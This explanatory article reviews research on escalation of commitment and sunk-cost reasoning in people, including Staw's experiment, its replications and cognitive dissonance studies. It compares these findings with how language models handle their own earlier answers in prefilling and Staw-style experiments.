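# Escalation of commitment in humans and language models compared

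## What counts as escalation of commitment, in a person or in a language model?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action because of having chosen it earlier, despite evidence that stopping or switching would be better. For example, a bank may keep lending to a borrower who cannot repay, or an employer may pay for more training for someone who did not improve after the last round. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw described the pattern in 1976, after an experiment in which business students divided research money between two divisions of a company. Management scholars have since studied it in bank lending, staff appraisals and professional basketball. More recently, researchers have given versions of Staw's task to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes repeat an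 earlier answer despite good contrary evidence, and sometimes abandon a correct one as soon as a user objects.

The definition is narrower than the everyday phrase "throwing good money after bad". Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, reserves the term for cases where "objective evidence indicates that continuing with an investment is unwise". They note that in many situations it is best to put more into a failing investment. The definition also requires that the commitment continue "because of the earlier choice". A manager who keeps funding a hopeless product because she has misread the sales figures is making a mistake, but it isn't escalation, because her decision to launch the product did not cause it.

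### The sunk-cost calculation

Suppose a company has spent 8 million on a project that is going badly. Another 2 million would finish it, with a 50% chance of a product worth 3 million and a 50% chance of nothing. The table gives the company's average final position, in millions, at those odds and at better ones.

| | 50% chance of success | 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −8 | −8 |
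| Continue | −8 − 2 + 1.5 = −8.5 | −8 − 2 + 2.4 = −7.6 |
| Continuing compared with stopping | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The 8 million appears in both branches and cancels. It is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no present decision can recover. The comparison would be the same if the company had spent 80 million, or nothing. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost still to come. With these figures, the break-even chance is two thirds.

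So persisting after bad news is not in itself an error. If a disappointing trial lowers the chance of success from 95% to 80%, the company should still finish. Quitting at that point would cost it 0.4 million on average, nearly as much as persisting costs at even odds. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) treats both quitting too early and persisting too long as errors, and studies them with a simplified poker game in which players either pay to turn over each new card or drop out. The visible cards determine the probability of losing, so the experimenters can work out which decision was right. They couldn't do this in a task like Staw's, where the reader learns that a division has done badly but has to judge its odds of recovery. A large further investment in that division could then be a reasonable bet.

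People find it hard to leave sunk costs out of their decisions. In 1981 a United States senator defended a half-built waterway by arguing that ending a project that had already taken $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote him in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* and then give a cleaner example. They asked students to imagine that they had bought two non-refundable ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip, though the only reason to prefer it was that they had paid more for it.

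Economists have found circumstances in which past spending should count. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who estimates a project's value, pays to start it, and only later learns what it will cost to finish. An investor with full memory finishes whenever the remaining cost is no greater than the estimated value, regardless of the starting cost. If the investor forgets the estimate but remembers the starting cost, a high starting cost is evidence that the estimate was high, since the investor would not otherwise have paid so much. It is then sensible to lean towards finishing. A high starting cost can also be a reason to abandon the project, if projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to finish. In Baliga and Ely's experiment, participants who could see all the figures leaned towards abandoning projects with high starting costs, and the tendency reversed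 when they had to remember the project's value.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add reputation and limits on money and time to the list of good reasons for continuing. The philosopher Ryan Doody similarly argues that it can be reasonable to carry on with a project so that one's conduct over time still makes a creditable story to other people. The company in the table knows its odds and has no audience, so these arguments do not justify its decision. They do mean that an observer who sees only the past spending and the decision to continue cannot yet call the decision irrational.

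### Sunk costs, the status quo and plain stubbornness

Sunk-cost reasoning and escalation of commitment overlap but are not the same. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) treat sunk-cost reasoning as one cause of escalation, and they distinguish two kinds of decision that were often conflated in earlier literature. In a progress decision, the kind involved in escalation of commitment, people choose whether to put more resources into an unfinished project. In a utilisation decision, they choose only whether to use something already paid for, as with the ski trips, where no one has to invest again and nothing has failed.

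Sunk costs can also sway people who had no part in the original choice. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether an airline company should spend its last million on a research project that was 90% complete, when a rival was already selling a better plane. When students were asked to imagine they were the company's president, 41 of 48 said yes. When they judged the decision as outsiders, 37 of 58 said yes. Most of the effect came from the money already spent, and only the remainder could have come from having made the original decision.

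People can also escalate their commitment to a position they have stated, even with little or no money invested. This case is more useful for language models, which have no funds to lose. Kelly and Milkman report that stock analysts with out-of-line forecasts for a company's yearly earnings moved further out of line after quarterly results had proved them wrong.

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people disproportionately do nothing or stick with their current or previous decision. In their hypothetical scenarios, simply describing an option as the existing arrangement led more people to choose it. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with about 600 American participants and found strong support for the bias in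 three. No one in these scenarios receives news of failure, and the participant need not have chosen the existing arrangement. Staying put can be sensible, since switching often takes money or effort and people usually understand the familiar option better, but the preference appeared even though the original scenarios ruled out switching costs.

Escalation of commitment differs from plain stubbornness, which is a general reluctance to change course, whoever set it. A stubborn executive defends a predecessor's plan as hard as her own. To demonstrate escalation, researchers must show that an executive defends her own plan harder than a predecessor's.

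### How a language model produces a conversation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds. A model that works this way is called autoregressive, because each token depends on all the text before it, including the text the model has just produced.

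That text is the model's context, which holds any instructions from the developer, everything the user has typed and all the model's replies so far. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* as a store that keeps every turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step. All entries have the same form, and a short marker at the start of each shows whether it came from the developer, the user or the model.

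A model's "own earlier answer" is therefore text under a particular marker, and an experimenter can put words there that the model did not produce, which is called prefilling. Li and colleagues gave 25 models identical messages and varied whether they appeared in the model's turn, the user's turn or the developer's instructions. In 13 of the models, the internal representations of a message were distinct when it was in the model's own turn. They found no such difference in the other 12, so it isn't safe to assume that every model treats its own words as a special category.

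A language model is trained in two stages. It first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues any document plausibly, and if the document is a conversation, it may write the user's next question as readily as an answer. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using example conversations and scores for good and bad replies. It can also change how the model responds to its own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same prompts, and the assistant's marker strengthened this effect. The base version processed both sets of replies almost identically.

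Neither stage of training continues during an ordinary conversation, so the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. By default, a new session starts with nothing from earlier sessions in its context. Some products save notes from past sessions and add them to the context of later ones as text.

### Own choice, someone else's choice, or no record of a choice

The definition calls for a comparison that holds the evidence fixed and varies only whether the decision-maker made the earlier choice, someone else made it, or the record of it is missing. For the project in the table, every participant would read the same figures. One group would have approved the project themselves, another would learn that a predecessor had approved it, and a third would see the spending and the odds with no mention of who approved it. If the first group continues more often than the second, having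 made the earlier choice affected the decision. Status quo bias and stubbornness would raise the continuation rate in both of those groups, and the 8 million would raise it in all three.

This comparison is hard to make cleanly with people. In these experiments, decision-makers are personally responsible if they made the first choice rather than inheriting it. But people tend to choose what they already like, so a group that chose the project consists mostly of people who favored it from the start, while a group that inherited it is mixed. The first group may therefore invest more simply because they like the project more. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* raises this problem and deals with it by asking players what they would have preferred. The third condition is even harder to create with people, because an experimenter can avoid mentioning a person's earlier choice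 but can't make them forget it or have them answer the same question again as if for the first time.

An experimenter can remove a language model's earlier answer from its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, gave models a question with two possible answers, such as the latitude of a Thai town, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each. They then presented the question again with advice from a second, fictitious model. The first model's turn contained its original answer in some runs and the letters "xx" in others. Because nothing outside the context carries over, a model shown "xx" has no record of its answer, and the researchers could put the same question to the same model in all 36 versions of the experiment without one run affecting another. The preference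 problem is also smaller, since a tester can place the same answer in the model's turn or in someone else's, regardless of what the model would have chosen.

Deleting a model's first answer is an imperfect control, because the weights that produced the answer remain and will tend to produce it again. A model that repeats its answer without seeing it is showing a stable opinion, so only the extra repetition when the answer is visible counts towards choice-supportive bias, the reluctance to leave an option because one has chosen it. The two versions of the prompt can also differ in more than whether the answer is visible. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, told the model that its original answer had been replaced, which is itself information.

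*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's task so that a model either made the first investment or inherited it from a predecessor. Only in the first version did the prompt add that senior management was watching and that the model's continued employment depended on sound judgement. A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the threat as easily as from ownership of the decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by describing a past decision, with evidence against it, and attributing it either to the model or to another actor. However, the model never made that decision; the prompt merely stated that it had. An answer the model generated, an answer prefilled in its turn and a statement that it once decided something are different inputs, and a model might respond to one and ignore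 the others.

### Likeness in behaviour

If a model kept funding a failing project more often when it had made the first investment itself, that would be escalation of commitment by the definition above, which covers behaviour and its cause but not feelings. The behaviour would not show that the model escalates for the same reasons people do, and psychologists disagree about what those reasons are. Kelly and Milkman list the wish to justify oneself (which they link to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when beliefs and actions conflict), the dislike of accepting a loss, and the fear of looking inconsistent to others. Any of these could lead a manager to keep funding the project.

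Models may also escalate because they inherited such biases from human writing, as Barkett and colleagues suggest. A program trained to continue text in which executives stand by their projects could reproduce the pattern with nothing at stake and no discomfort to relieve. Li and colleagues leave subjective experience out of their study because it has no accepted third-person test. They instead altered a few internal directions that distinguished a model's own messages from a user's, which stopped models from recognizing their own messages. Unlike a count of investment decisions, this kind of intervention provides evidence about mechanism.

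## Do people really put more into a failing choice because it was theirs?

The usual evidence that people put more into a failing choice because it was theirs is an experiment Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. His 240 participants were business students who volunteered for course credit. Each played a financial executive at a fictitious company with falling profits and two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. The students saw ten years of sales and earnings for both. Half then had to choose one division to receive all of an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that someone else had already made this choice.

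The students then saw figures from five years later in the story. Half saw that the division that had received the money was back in profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and the rest saw the reverse. Everyone then had $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion. The four groups, of about sixty students each, differed in personal responsibility and in whether the chosen division had done well or badly.

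*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money, about $13.0 million, back into their division after bad results, but only 46.0%, about $9.2 million, after good ones. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. The students who gave the most to the original division were those who had both picked it and seen it fail. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first choice.

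Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students could not calculate the odds, so they could rationally justify investing in either division. For example, a student might give more after bad results because a struggling division seems to need research money more than a profitable one does. But a student who inherited the choice could have the same reason. So investing more after bad results than after good ones is weak evidence of escalation unless the experiment also includes people who inherited the choice, and some replications did not include them.

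### Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment

Armstrong and colleagues got the original case materials from Staw and changed the investment from research to advertising, and later to product design. In the first experiment, 79 MBA students gave the division they had first chosen 57.8% of the new money after bad results and 58.8% after good ones. Over seven such comparisons, the averages were 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones, and the successful division got more in five of the seven. These results clearly fail to replicate what Staw found among students responsible for the first choice. However, all 365 participants had made the first choice themselves, so the experiments could not show whether people favour their own failing division over someone else's.

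In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition where Staw's effect had been strongest and found no escalation there either. Participants with some personality types cut funding for the division they had chosen, and others split the money about evenly. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants gave the failing division an average of 46% of the money.

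Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's design with all four groups. They translated his materials into Polish and recruited 425 people, of whom 365 remained after they dropped those who had rushed through the survey or taken far too long. Participants gave somewhat more to a division that had done well. Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83, where the usual threshold for a finding is below 0.05), and there was no sign of Staw's interaction (p = 0.70). The researchers also checked whether participants had simply lost interest and split the money evenly. Only 40 had done so, and excluding them hardly changed the results.

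This is the most direct evidence against Staw, but it has limits. Staw asked the responsible students to justify their first choice briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped that step because writing a justification also improves people's memory of the material, but writing one may also have helped make Staw's students feel committed. The full sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two halves of the participants. But only half of them received bad news, so the comparison between own and inherited failures included roughly 180 people and could have missed an effect of that size. The result makes a large effect in this task unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

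Other replications fall between those two results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment using the standard protocols of experimental economics. They varied who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data, reports "partial support" for Staw. The open-science group FORRT's index of replications lists one failure to replicate *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, by Białek and colleagues, and one mixed result, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022).

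Even where responsibility has an effect, it may be brief. In 1977 Staw and his colleague Frederick Fox gave participants a series of funding decisions and found that the effect of responsibility did not last. Armstrong and colleagues cite two later studies, from 1986 and 1991, in which people escalated at first and stopped after repeated bad news. People may give their own choice the benefit of the doubt once or twice and then learn, which would be a much milder failing than the phrase "knee-deep in the big muddy" suggests.

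### Experiments with real money

Staw's students invested imaginary money, as did the participants in most later experiments. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* instead used a simplified poker game that paid players real money. In the first experiment, 51 people at a German university each played 100 rounds, and each further card cost more than the one before. In half of the rounds, the computer had already turned over some cards and paid for them from the player's points. After allowing for the probability of losing, players were more likely to pay for another card when they, rather than the computer, had made the previous investment.

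The second and third experiments also recorded players' preferences, and compared players' own investments with those an algorithm made either at random or optimally, based on the odds. Preference and responsibility each made players more likely to continue. Players were still more likely to reinvest after their own decisions than after the algorithm's optimal ones, so they were not continuing simply because they had better hands.

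In the same experiments, responsibility for the earlier investment sometimes led to better decisions. Players who had made that investment were more likely to stay in a bad hand, but they were also less likely to quit a hand that was worth continuing. Having made the choice appears to make people more likely to continue in general. A researcher who tests only failing projects will miss the cases where this tendency helps.

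Other experiments with real incentives have found less escalation. In *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had participants start a project and then decide whether to invest more in it. They varied the size of the first investment and who was responsible for it. Responsibility made no difference, and participants were less likely to continue when the first investment was larger, the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. Yet many of the same participants showed a strong sunk-cost effect when answering questions about imaginary projects. Answers about how to invest a company's money in a hypothetical case may therefore be a poor guide to how people invest their own.

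In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) found a sunk cost effect with real effort. Participants worked at a task to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, explained only about a third of this result. The rest is consistent with people being reluctant to give up what they had worked for. It is not evidence that they were defending a decision, because they had earned the lottery rather than chosen it over an alternative.

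### Making a choice and liking it

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes a 2009 study in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured people's preferences and found that these preferences explained the whole effect of responsibility, both on hypothetical investments and on sticking to a strategy in a task. On this view, a manager keeps funding her project because she still thinks it is the better one, and a successor who shared her opinion would do the same.

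The poker results count against the idea that preference explains everything, and so does a 2012 meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Sleesman and colleagues. They found that preferring the initial option had a small effect on escalation, too small, in their judgment, to explain the effects of responsibility. But they also found that people escalated no more in studies where they had really made the first choice than in studies that assigned it to them. This fits neither explanation well, because people who really chose should both like their option more and feel more responsible for it. The pooled figures will also be too high if journals were more likely to publish striking effects than null results.

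Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, studied how people handle information between getting bad news about an investment and investing again. Researchers in an influential 1987 study had concluded that people responsible for a failure look for information that supports their original decision. In three experiments, including a larger repeat of that study, Schultze and colleagues found no such bias in how people searched. But responsible participants gave more weight to information in favour of reinvesting when they evaluated it, which accounted for part of the effect of responsibility on how much they invested.

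The finding is plausible because people can easily make sure they read both sides, but they are much less likely to notice that they are judging the unwelcome evidence more harshly. It also suggests that escalation should be weak when the evidence of failure is unambiguous, because such evidence is hard to interpret generously. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which unambiguous evidence did reduce escalation.

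### Rival explanations and what they predict

Psychologists have proposed several other explanations for why people continue with a failing project, some of which have nothing to do with whose decision it was. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the person who made the choice and a successor see the same bad results.

| Explanation | Why the person continues | Should the original chooser continue more than a successor? |
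|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would mean admitting a mistake | Yes |
| Preference | The person still likes the option | Yes, unless the successor likes it equally |
| Loss framing | A further gamble might wipe out the loss | Yes, if the successor does not count the earlier spending as a loss |
| Nearness to completion | Little remains to be done | No |
| Dislike of waste | Stopping would throw away what has been spent | No, or only slightly |
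| Action framing | Bad news creates an urge to do something | No |
| Reputation | Other people think better of those who persist | Yes, if they know who made the choice |

Staw attributed the effect to self-justification, an idea derived from the theory of cognitive dissonance. This explanation fits the experiments in which responsibility matters, but it does not easily account for why the effect fades, since a second failure should leave a person with even more to justify.

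Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each extra unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a company has spent 8 million and could spend another 2 million for a chance at a product worth 10 million. Continuing is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above 20%. Now suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. An executive who counts from the start of the project sees a certain loss of 8 million if she stops, with a pain of 2.83. If she continues, she will either break even or lose 10 million, with a pain of 3.16. Since losing 10 million hurts only slightly more than losing 8 million, she will continue if the chance of success is above about 11%.

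A successor who counts gains and losses from today loses nothing by stopping, while continuing will either gain him 8 million or lose him 2 million. If the pleasure of gains also grows with the square root, he will continue only if the chance of success is at least 33%. At any chance between 11% and 33%, the executive would continue and the successor would stop, even though neither is trying to justify a past decision. An experiment that finds an effect of responsibility therefore doesn't by itself show whether self-justification or loss framing caused it.

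The evidence on framing is mixed. In the poker game, players were more likely to reinvest when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. Martens and Orzen also found that a financial loss changed how people responded to bad news. But in Negrini and colleagues' experiment, people facing losses invested less.

The effect of sunk costs is hard to separate from the effect of being close to finishing, because projects that have used most of their budget are usually almost finished. The airline project in Arkes and Blumer's question, for example, was 90% complete. In 1993 Conlon and Garland varied the money spent and how complete the project was separately, and found that people responded to completion and not to the money. Responding to completion need not be an error, since a project that is almost finished has less left to pay for.

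Dislike of waste better explains the ski trips, since students who chose the more expensive trip may have felt that skipping it would waste more money. The same feeling could keep a successor spending on a project that someone else began, so this explanation predicts that people will respond to sunk costs whether or not they made the original choice. In Negrini and colleagues' task, however, people who were more averse to waste did not react more strongly to sunk costs.

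Feldman and Wong proposed in 2018 that people escalate partly because bad news makes them want to act. In most escalation experiments, continuing means actively investing more, while stopping means doing nothing. Feldman and Wong ran four experiments in which they described either continuing or stopping as the active option. People escalated more when continuing was the action, with a combined difference of 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The wording of the options can therefore change how much people escalate even when the money and the person responsible stay the same. Comparisons between two groups, or between a person and a language model, need to keep this wording constant.

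According to the reputation explanation, people escalate because others reward them for it. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they persisted after a prior investment. Without a prior investment, the ratings reversed. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had escalated than to people who had cut their losses. The trust was partly deserved, as those who had escalated later returned 15% more money. Persisting with a bad project can therefore benefit a manager even when it costs her company money.

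However, people in those experiments escalated just as often in private as in public. If they had been weighing their reputation in the moment, they should have escalated less when no one was watching. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards beforehand and apply them even when alone. Reputation would then help explain why the habit exists, but what triggers it in a particular decision would remain an open question.

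### Which human results can serve as a baseline

The most often quoted result, that people put more money into their failing choice than into a successful one, is also the least secure. Armstrong and colleagues did not find it, and the Polish participants in Białek and colleagues' 2021 study put more into the successful choice. This matters for comparisons with language models because Barkett and colleagues, who gave Staw's task to a model, used his 1976 results as their human baseline. A model that moved its money to the successful division would be behaving much like the Polish participants, so that evidence alone would not show that it is more rational than people.

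The effect of responsibility has better support, though its size is uncertain. It appears in the poker experiments, in the work of Schultze and colleagues and, in some form, in Martens and Orzen's data, but not in the experiments by Negrini and by Białek. Much of the positive evidence comes from German universities, and Białek and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. Having made a choice probably makes people somewhat more likely to continue with it, mostly when the evidence is ambiguous and before there have been many failures.

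The poker game is a better template than Staw's task for testing a model, because its odds are known and it separates making a choice from liking it. The work on how people evaluate information suggests a second measurement that needs no money. An experimenter can show the same mixed evidence to someone who made the choice and someone who did not, and compare how much weight each gives to the unfavourable part.

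## Why might acting on a position make people believe it?

Staw's self-justification account is based on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which covers far more than investment. The theory predicts that people who say something they don't believe, or who choose between two things they like about equally, will then shift their opinions to fit what they did. Psychologists have been testing it since the 1950s. In the largest test so far, published in 2024, opinions did shift, but whether people were free to refuse made no difference, although most later versions of the theory predict that it should.

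### Festinger's theory and Staw's use of it

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) considers what people know about the world and their own behaviour. Two pieces of this knowledge are dissonant if knowing one would lead a person to expect the opposite of the other, as when someone stands unprotected in the rain and doesn't get wet. Festinger compares dissonance to hunger because it drives people to reduce it. They can change what they do, what they think or how they see the facts. If they can't undo what they did, the main way to reduce the dissonance is to change their opinion.

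Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, give a rough formula for dissonance. It depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything a person knows that conflicts with an action and C is everything that supports it. Suppose a student has called a dull task fun, and the conflict with his real opinion has a weight of 4. If his only excuse is a small payment with a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If the payment is large and has a weight of 12, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25, so he has less reason to change his mind about the task. These weights are invented, and the theory provides no way to measure real ones, so it is hard to predict how much dissonance a given situation should produce.

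In Staw's task, an executive whose division has failed can't take back her first investment, so she looks for a way to see the choice as sound. She may decide that the division had bad luck or that the first sum was too small, and either belief makes a further investment look sensible. This explanation requires her to change her opinion and then spend money because of it, whereas most dissonance experiments measure only the change of opinion.

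### Paying students to call a dull task fun

In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers lead people to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. Festinger and Carlsmith ran the best-known one with 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, and another half-hour giving square pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant couldn't come. He offered the student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the session had been enjoyable. A control group skipped this step. Finally, each student rated the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable) for an interviewer who didn't know which group he was in.

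The control group's ratings averaged −0.45. Students paid $20 averaged −0.05, which was not reliably different, while students paid $1 averaged +1.35. If rewards simply strengthened whatever people did to earn them, the $20 group should have changed most.

Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether the $1 students had convinced themselves by putting more effort into their performance. They secretly recorded the conversations and had two raters judge them without knowing how much each student had received. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, including how convincing they were, so greater effort can't explain the result.

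The experiment was small, with 20 students per group in the final analysis, and the key differences were statistically significant but not strongly so (p = 0.02 and 0.03). Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had guessed the purpose, and others had refused the job, told the woman the truth or asked for her phone number so they could explain later. People who resist in these ways may also be the least likely to change their opinion, so dropping them could have exaggerated the effect.

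Festinger reports a similar result from Arthur Cohen, who paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinions. The less he paid them, the more their opinions moved towards the position they had argued.

### Why the theory came to depend on free choice

People can excuse saying something they don't believe by pointing to the money they were paid or to having had no choice. From the late 1960s, researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied whether people felt free to refuse. In the usual version, an experimenter reminds half the participants that writing the essay is voluntary and instructs the other half to write it, and nearly everyone does. "I had to" belongs in C in the formula, so participants in the low-choice group should feel less dissonance and change their attitudes less. Researchers have since given a version of this task to OpenAI's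 language model GPT-4o.

In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe how later versions of the theory made choice a necessary condition, although Festinger's original was broader. Choice also helped to separate dissonance from rival explanations. Someone who has to write an essay thinks up much the same arguments as someone who volunteers, so a difference in how much their attitudes change can't come from the arguments alone.

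Free choice plays the same role here as personal responsibility in Staw's task. In both cases, dissonance theory predicts that people will defend an action only if they can't blame it on someone else. If choice doesn't matter for essays, dissonance is also a weaker explanation for escalation.

### Self-perception and self-persuasion

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people can come to believe a position they acted on without feeling any discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer who hears a student praise a task for $1 will probably conclude that he liked it, but will put the praise down to the money if he received $20. A student who applies the same reasoning to himself will give the ratings that Festinger and Carlsmith found. The theory also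 predicts that choice matters, since an essay that someone had to write reveals little about what they think.

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory make different predictions about discomfort. If dissonance causes the attitude change, people should feel uneasy, and the change should disappear when they can blame the unease on something else. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants a placebo before they wrote an essay. Participants who expected the pill to make them tense did not shift their attitudes, even when they had freely chosen to write. Self-perception theory doesn't predict this, because a pill gives no information about whether the writer meant what they wrote. The experiment had only about ten people per condition.

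The strength of the earlier attitude should also matter. Self-perception should work best when people have no firm view of a task and have to infer one. People who firmly oppose a policy already know their view, and arguing for the policy should produce strong dissonance. In 1977 Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that both theories were right in different cases, with self-perception applying when people argue for a position close to their own and dissonance when they argue for one they reject.

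Another, simpler explanation is self-persuasion. People who have to think of reasons for a position may find some of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith cite experiments from the 1950s in which people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one or only listened. This explanation requires neither discomfort nor free choice.

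### The 39-laboratory replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based their test on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had 30 students write about banning alcohol on campus. The effect in 1983 was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the average in pooled studies of the method. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The researchers preregistered their design and main analyses after expert review. They excluded one laboratory that lost too many participants, as well as students who had guessed the purpose or didn't expect to be at the same university the next year, which left 3,822 students for the main comparison.

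At almost every laboratory, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which most students strongly opposed. Students in two of the three conditions wrote arguments for the rise, supposedly for a university committee. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter reminded them that taking part was "completely voluntary", asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter just told them to begin. Students in the third condition also had a free choice, but they suggested other topics for the committee to look into. The table gives the average results, and its row for change covers only students who had also rated the policy at least a week earlier.

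| | Essay for the policy, high choice | Essay for the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

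Students in the high-choice condition felt freer than those in the low-choice condition, but they were no more favourable to higher fees. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so a choice effect of even a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely in this design. However, high-choice students who argued for higher fees were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote the neutral essay. The shift was modest, and most students still opposed higher fees. Support also rose by about half a point among students who wrote the neutral essay, so roughly half of the one-point rise among those who argued for higher fees probably had other causes.

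Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay's effect tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as Festinger would expect. Vaidis and colleagues see this as evidence against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. But discomfort can accompany attitude change without causing it. Among high-choice students who argued for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable supported it less, and allowing for discomfort did not reduce the essay's effect. The researchers caution that they didn't design the study to test the role of feelings.

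The lack of a choice effect is a problem for both self-perception and the choice-based versions of dissonance theory, since both predict that people will discount an essay they had to write. Self-persuasion is the simplest explanation for the attitude results, because students in both conditions had to think of arguments for higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule it out.

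### The dispute over the replication

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answers several published criticisms. The most serious comes from the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who point out that the low-choice students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free to refuse, they may have experienced dissonance too, and the experiment would have had no real low-choice condition. Modern consent procedures, which stress that participation is voluntary, could have contributed to that feeling of freedom.

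Sleegers and colleagues accept that perceived choice was higher than in most earlier work, but they found nine earlier studies with even higher ratings in the low-choice condition, whose researchers still interpreted their results as support for dissonance. The choice instructions moved the ratings by about two points on a nine-point scale. If attitude change rises steadily with perceived choice, a gap that large should have produced some difference in attitude change. The objection is stronger if dissonance takes full effect above some threshold of perceived choice and both groups were past it. Some theorists hold that view, but the field has never agreed on it.

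Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free students said they had felt rather than by the instructions they received. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match the essay. The classic theory predicts this, but nobody assigned students to feel free, and Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free while writing and also been less willing to change their minds. They add that the relationship was reversed among students who wrote the neutral essay, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

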